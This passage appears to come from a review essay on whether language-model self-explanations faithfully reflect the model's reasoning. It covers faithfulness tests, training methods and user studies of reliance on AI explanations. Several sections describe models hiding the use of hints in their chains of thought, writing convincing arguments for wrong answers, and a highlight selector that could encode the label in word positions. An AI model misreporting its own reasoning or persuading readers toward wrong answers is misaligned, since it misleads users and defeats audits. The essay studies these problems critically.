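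These scores depend on the edits having worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether each edited model found its supposedly faithful explanation more probable than the other one. It nearly always did on fact checking, but less than half the time on an analogy task, so the analogy scores are weak evidence about the tests. In the main experiments, each edit was a statement in the prompt. When Zaman and Srivastava edited Qwen's parameters instead, the score for dots fell from 0.824 to 0.459. They report a correlation of 0.91 between the two sets of fact-checking scores, but it results from two tests that scored almost zero both times. Among the other six tests, the correlation is negative.

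Some tests score near zero because they return only yes or no. They often give both explanations the same verdict, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. The yes-or-no form of the test that replaces the chain with dots scored 0.008 on fact checking with Qwen because it almost never told the two explanations apart, not because it rated the wrong one higher. Zaman and Srivastava later used this form to argue that many chains that don't mention the hint were faithful after all, but their own benchmark gives little reason to rely on it for that.

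Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, asked whether different faithfulness tests measure the same thing. Their procedure, FaithMATE, has a model write several chains of thought for each question, scores them with one test, and trains the model towards the highest-scoring chain. One version also trains it away from the lowest-scoring chain. If the tests measure the same thing, training for a better score on one should improve scores on the others.

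Among the four tests that alter the chain, training for one improved scores on another in 45 of 72 cases on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions, compared with the 36 expected by chance. Training models to react to inserted mistakes worsened their rewording scores in 8 of 12 cases. A plausible reason is that models score well on the first test by reacting to changes in the chain and on the second by ignoring them.

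Training for the forgetting test carried over to other tests more consistently, improving scores on the four tests that alter the chain and on CC-SHAP in 24 of 30 cases on science questions and 23 of 25 on logic questions. The second count leaves out one model's results under one of the two types of training. All the gains were small, averaging 0.02 or less on scales about one or two units long. The researchers recommend the forgetting test as the better training target, but they do not claim that it measures faithfulness correctly, because no test can be shown to do so without a known ground truth.

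One of their examples shows why a better score is hard to interpret. A Qwen model was given the fact that rest is good for health and asked for a good way to improve health. It chose a spa trip. Before training, the model wrote a chain that expressed doubt that a spa trip improves health in general. After training, its chain linked the spa to rest and the given fact. The new chain supports the answer better, and a reader would find it more convincing, but we can't tell from the text alone whether it more accurately describes how the model chose the spa.

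### Training explanations on attribution scores

If a model tends to name the wrong words when it explains its answers, attribution scores could supply better ones. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi et al., 2025) describes a simple version of this. An attribution method picks the word that seems to have mattered most for an answer, and the model is then trained on explanations limited to that word. This training made self-explanations more faithful on all the classification tasks and in all three styles of explanation. The improvement also showed signs of carrying over to longer explanations and new tasks, which suggests that the models learned more than a fixed answer format.

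*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025; presented at an ACL conference in 2026) evaluates whole explanations. It scores how much each part of the input influenced the answer and how much it influenced the explanation, then compares the two sets of scores. The parts that influence an answer most often differ from those that its explanation stresses. Training can then teach the model to prefer explanations whose scores are closer to the answer's.

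A close match is a reasonable requirement, but an explanation can meet it and still be wrong. If a model explains 36 + 59 by describing carrying the 1, the explanation depends on the same digits as the answer, so the scores could match perfectly even if the model computed the sum another way. The method can correct which parts of the input an explanation relies on, but not its description of the steps in between. It also relies on attribution scores, and the planted shortcuts showed that an attribution method can be reliable on one model and poor on the next. If the scores are wrong for a model, training will teach it to give the wrong reasons more consistently.

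Other researchers train models to mention hints directly. Arcuschin and colleagues cite an experiment in which such training reduced undetected use of unwanted cues from 88% to 6%. Zaman and Srivastava object that the test cases closely resembled the training cases, so it is unclear whether the model would report an influence it had not been trained to report. Madsen and colleagues had proposed checking this by training a model on one kind of explanation, such as edits, and testing it only on other kinds.

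## What explanations do to the people who read them

The checks described so far require rerunning a model on altered inputs, changing its training data or examining its internals. Most readers of an explanation can do none of these. They have to decide how far to rely on the model using only its answer, its explanation and what they already know about the subject.

### What a reader can notice

A reader may notice that an explanation contradicts the answer, gets a fact wrong or makes no sense. An explanation can have none of these faults and still be unfaithful, as the model's account of how it added 36 and 59 was.

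False reasoning can be hard to spot. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) collected explanations that language models wrote in support of wrong answers. In one example, the first sentence describes two young boys in shorts and sandals throwing pebbles from a dirt path into a body of water, and the second states that two boys are throwing pebbles into water. The second follows from the first, but GPT-4 argued for the wrong label, "neutral", because the second sentence leaves out the clothes and the path. This confuses whether the sentence follows with whether it is complete. In a randomised trial reported by the MIT Media Lab, deceptive AI explanations could be more persuasive than accurate ones.

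These results concern explanations that are wrong about the subject matter. To test whether people can detect an unfaithful explanation, experimenters have to know what the model used. Adebayo and colleagues knew this because they had planted a shortcut in a dog-breed classifier, and the heat maps made people only slightly more doubtful of the classifier. In most experiments with readers, nobody knows what the model used. These experiments measure whether people follow a model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, which matters a great deal in practice but doesn't test whether the explanation is faithful.

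### Puzzles and verbal arguments

*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments of this kind. In the first, 27 people solved puzzles that asked for the missing panel in a three-by-three grid of shapes. They chose an answer, saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a heat map or an explanation written by a language model. They could change their choice each time. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but hardly changed their confidence, which went from 3.66 to 3.61 on a scale from 1 to 5. The explanation then raised their confidence to 3.81 without improving their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

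The second experiment divided 100 people into five groups of 20. One group worked alone, and the other four saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heat map, or the model's probability for each of the eight options. Everyone attempted ten puzzles, and the AI's answer was wrong on four. Cohen and colleagues counted how often people rejected a wrong answer and found the right one. People who saw written explanations did so 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities.

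With 20 people facing four wrong answers each, these percentages correspond to 13 and 30 corrections out of 80. The first version of the paper reports a highly significant difference in recovery between the groups, but the test statistic is the same as the one for accuracy (H = 50.55), which looks like a copying error. A revised version, retitled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gives p = 0.055 for the four kinds of AI support, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Cohen and colleagues also dropped the claim of a general paradox.

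The comparison has a further weakness, because the groups differed in more than the kind of support. The written explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and concerned its own answers, while the probabilities came from DCNet, a specialised puzzle-solving network. The puzzles may have differed too, since Cohen and colleagues selected them separately for each group to give each group six right answers and four wrong ones. A list of probabilities also shows which option the model ranked second, and that may be the right one.

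Overall accuracy differed much less than recovery, at 57.0% with written explanations and 60.5% with probabilities. If a is the share of cases in which the AI is right, then

accuracy = a · (right answers followed) + (1 − a) · (wrong answers corrected)

People followed right answers 84.2% of the time with written explanations and 75.8% with probabilities. With a = 0.6, these rates give the two accuracies above. If the same rates held for a better model, people would be more accurate with written explanations than with probabilities once the model was right more than about 72% of the time. The rates might well change, but the formula shows that the same effect on readers can be harmful with one model and helpful with another.

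The third experiment gave 80 people, in four groups, logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was again right on six questions out of ten, but the results were very different.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
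| Explanation by human experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Here the written explanations helped people accept right answers and correct wrong ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that words suit a verbal task, whereas people solving a visual puzzle must translate words back into shapes. The prompt may matter just as much, because it asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on every answer option, which let readers compare the case for the recommended option with the case for the others. The probabilities were less useful than in the puzzles because ChatGPT-5 often gave its answer a probability close to 1, whether the answer was right or wrong.

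A larger experiment found no such benefit. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues gave 559 people ten LSAT-style problems and showed them the AI's answer alone, with its full reasoning, or with a summary of the reasoning. People who saw the summary did about as well as those who saw only the answer. The results may differ because a summary of how a model reached one answer gives readers less to compare than a comment on each option.

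Experiments in other fields found that explanations make people more likely to follow the AI, whether or not it is right. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (2025), Khanna, Wang and colleagues had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points in the 73% of cases where the AI was right, and lowered it where the AI was wrong. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes a study of evaluators who screened real entries to a social-impact competition. Recommendations alone improved their decisions. Adding written explanations made the evaluators follow the recommendations more often but did not improve their decisions further.

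Explanations also need to be compared with simpler kinds of help. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) found that people working with an AI did better on every task than either the people or the AI alone, but that adding explanations gave no apparent improvement over just showing the AI's confidence. It also criticised earlier studies that favoured explanations, because the AI in them was so much better than the people that letting it decide alone would have given the best results.

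### Explanations beside the evidence

In fact-checking, a reader can compare an explanation with the documents behind it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims each, with a verdict from a Qwen model and the model's certainty as a percentage. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and the third saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and the percentage. Everyone could open two evidence documents in the same window. They had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

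Almost two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In earlier studies, where the evidence was behind a link to another website, 10 to 28% of people looked at it. Participants in *Show me the evidence* reported relying on the documents in 67.8% of their decisions and on the explanation in 51.8%. The explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading, since 83% of the group without a real explanation opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% of the other two groups.

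The model was right about half of the claims. People used its verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong. They used wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time with verdict explanations, 32.1% with uncertainty explanations and 35.5% without a real explanation. These differences were not statistically significant, so explanations did not noticeably increase reliance on wrong verdicts, although the experiment could have missed a small effect.

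Warren and colleagues credit the documents for this, but their experiment can't confirm it because every group had access to them. The closest comparison is in the thesis by Sun, who worked on the study. Participants accepted the verdict in 50% of the decisions for which they reported using the evidence, and in 64% of the others. But they chose when to use the evidence, and one participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Doubt may therefore have prompted them to read the evidence, rather than resulted from reading it. Less agreement also isn't necessarily better, since half of the verdicts were correct.

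In the study, people who trusted the system more reported using explanations somewhat more (r = 0.26) and evidence somewhat less (r = −0.29). They also tended to follow the verdicts more across the whole sample (r = 0.425), but the study reports a negative correlation within each of the three groups. The groups had nearly the same average trust and similar rates of following the verdicts, so at least one of these figures is almost certainly wrong.

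Readers' ratings are a poor measure of what an explanation contains. The group that saw only a repetition of the verdict and the percentage reported using this "explanation" in 34% of its decisions. It rated the sentence's usefulness at 4.70 out of 7, close to the 5.12 that the other group gave real explanations of the verdict.

One of the claims stated that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it, and the model judged it false with 31% certainty. The heading of the first document began "No, a professor didn't say" and then repeated the claim that a windmill will "never generate" the energy invested in it. The uncertainty explanation listed this heading as evidence against the claim, and then listed the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested" from the same heading as evidence for it. A reader who opens the document can see that the second item leaves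 out the "No" and the "didn't", but can't tell from the document whether the model misread the heading or whether the mistake arose only in the explanation.

### Reading a highlight as a person's reason

Readers can also draw a false conclusion from an explanation that is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, studied models that many researchers regarded as faithful by design. Such a model has two parts. A selector chooses some words of the text x, and a predictor sees only those words and chooses the label:

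label = predictor(selector(x) ⊙ x)

where the selector's output is 1 for each word kept and 0 for each word hidden, and ⊙ applies it to the text. The highlight consists of the words kept. It is faithful in the sense that the predictor had no other words to use.

Jacovi and Goldberg invented a film review to show what can go wrong: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose the selector, which chooses the words to highlight, has learned to associate "Iran" with bad reviews. It has also learned from highlights made by people, who would not give "Iran" as a reason, so it sends "disappointed" to the predictor, which labels the review negative. The highlight correctly shows what the predictor received. But replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would have made the label positive, because the selector would have chosen different words.

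A selector could even communicate the label through the positions of the highlighted words, regardless of their meaning. Jacovi and Goldberg tested this by training another network to predict the models' decisions from only the pattern of kept and hidden positions. For one model that classified long film reviews, this network was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the pattern contained information about the label, but not that the predictor used it.

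Jacovi and Goldberg explain the problem with two ideas from psychology. Causal attribution means tracing the events that led to an action, and social attribution means supplying the intentions behind it. People attribute intentions so readily that, in a well-known experiment from 1944, they ascribed emotions and intentions to moving geometric shapes. In the same way, a reader who sees "disappointed" highlighted will think of a critic who noticed the complaint and gave it too much weight. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ask that an explanation be faithful and that the model also work the way readers will naturally infer from it.

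For highlights, Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two such inferences. A reader may take the highlight as a summary of everything that informed the decision, or as evidence for a decision already made. The selector and predictor don't guarantee that either inference is correct. They propose reversing the order, so that the predictor first labels the whole text, the selector then looks for a highlight, and a final step checks that the predictor gives the same label to the highlighted words alone. This guarantees that the highlight supports the label.

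The new procedure is an improvement, but its guarantee is narrow. If "disappointed" is enough for a negative label, the procedure can still highlight it and leave out "Iran". The highlighted word would be correct evidence for the label, but a reader who took it as the reason for the model's prediction would be as wrong as before. An interface would have to state whether it shows evidence or reasons, and readers would have to remember which.

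### Plausibility and usefulness as aims

Jacovi and Goldberg call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. People explain things for purposes such as teaching, assigning blame or justifying themselves. Justification serves the person explaining, but someone reading about a model's decision wants to understand it and doesn't benefit from being persuaded to accept a wrong one.

That is a good argument against trying to make explanations convincing, but it doesn't apply to making them intelligible, which the word "plausibility" also covers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) adds that plausibility depends on the reader. Technical language may convince a patient while a doctor sees that the reasoning is flawed. For subjective tasks such as recognising hate speech, people give different and equally valid reasons for the same label, so judging an explanation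 against a single human one is too strict.

Herrewijnen and colleagues mainly propose judging explanations by actionability, meaning how well they help people make informed decisions and act on them. They accept that the faithfulness of self-explanations is doubtful, and suggest treating these explanations as arguments for people to evaluate. A medical system could present the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. Different models could present arguments for different views. A language model could also put the results of an attribution method into plain words, though it may leave things out or invent causes.

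*Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability, reports a survey in which 38.2% of practitioners could not fit explanations into their work and 44.1% struggled to communicate them to decision-makers. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues that researchers should judge an insight by the specific decisions and interventions it makes possible. It also cites Bau's counterargument in defense of curiosity-driven research, which is that nobody can predict which techniques will prove useful.

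*From Plausible to Actionable* proposes experiments but contains none. For decision support, researchers would measure whether people decide more accurately, do less work and change fewer correct answers to wrong ones. Cohen and colleagues measured accuracy. Such experiments can show that an explanation is useful to its readers, but not that it is faithful, because even random highlights can improve decisions if they look better when the model's answer is right.

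Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves write that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon", and say that actionability complements faithfulness but does not replace it. This is hard to reconcile with treating self-explanations as arguments, because their value would then not depend on how the model reached its answer. The two positions are consistent only if we distinguish actions that rely on claims about the subject matter from actions that rely on claims about the model.

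### Checking the answer or checking the model

The verdict explanation for the windmill claim includes the statement that a good site can repay the energy within three years. A fact-checker can look for this statement in the document, and if it is there, it counts against the claim whether or not the model used it. Readers can also check a step in a proof or run a program without knowing how the model produced it. For these uses, an explanation is good if it makes checking easier. Readers still need some protection against one-sided arguments, because checking the findings that support a diagnosis doesn't reveal a finding that the model left out. Asking for the evidence on both sides, as Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest, helps.

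In debugging, bias audits and accountability, people use an explanation to learn about the model, so the explanation needs to be faithful even if they can check the answer. Records may confirm a defendant's earlier convictions, but they don't show that a program's prediction depended on those convictions and not on the defendant's address. Herrewijnen and colleagues think self-explanations could support auditing and debugging if developers add safeguards such as restricted prompts and a verification step. Restricting the prompt doesn't make an explanation faithful, and verification helps only if it compares the explanation with independent evidence about the model. If developers make that comparison, even a doubtful explanation can be a useful lead, as when descriptions of Claude's activations led developers to the mistranslated training examples.

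Without a faithful explanation, a developer may fix the wrong thing. The model mislabelled the review of the film about Iran, and the highlighted word, "disappointed", suggests the easy fix of training it on more favourable reviews that contain that word. The model might then handle "disappointed" better but still mark down films about Iran.
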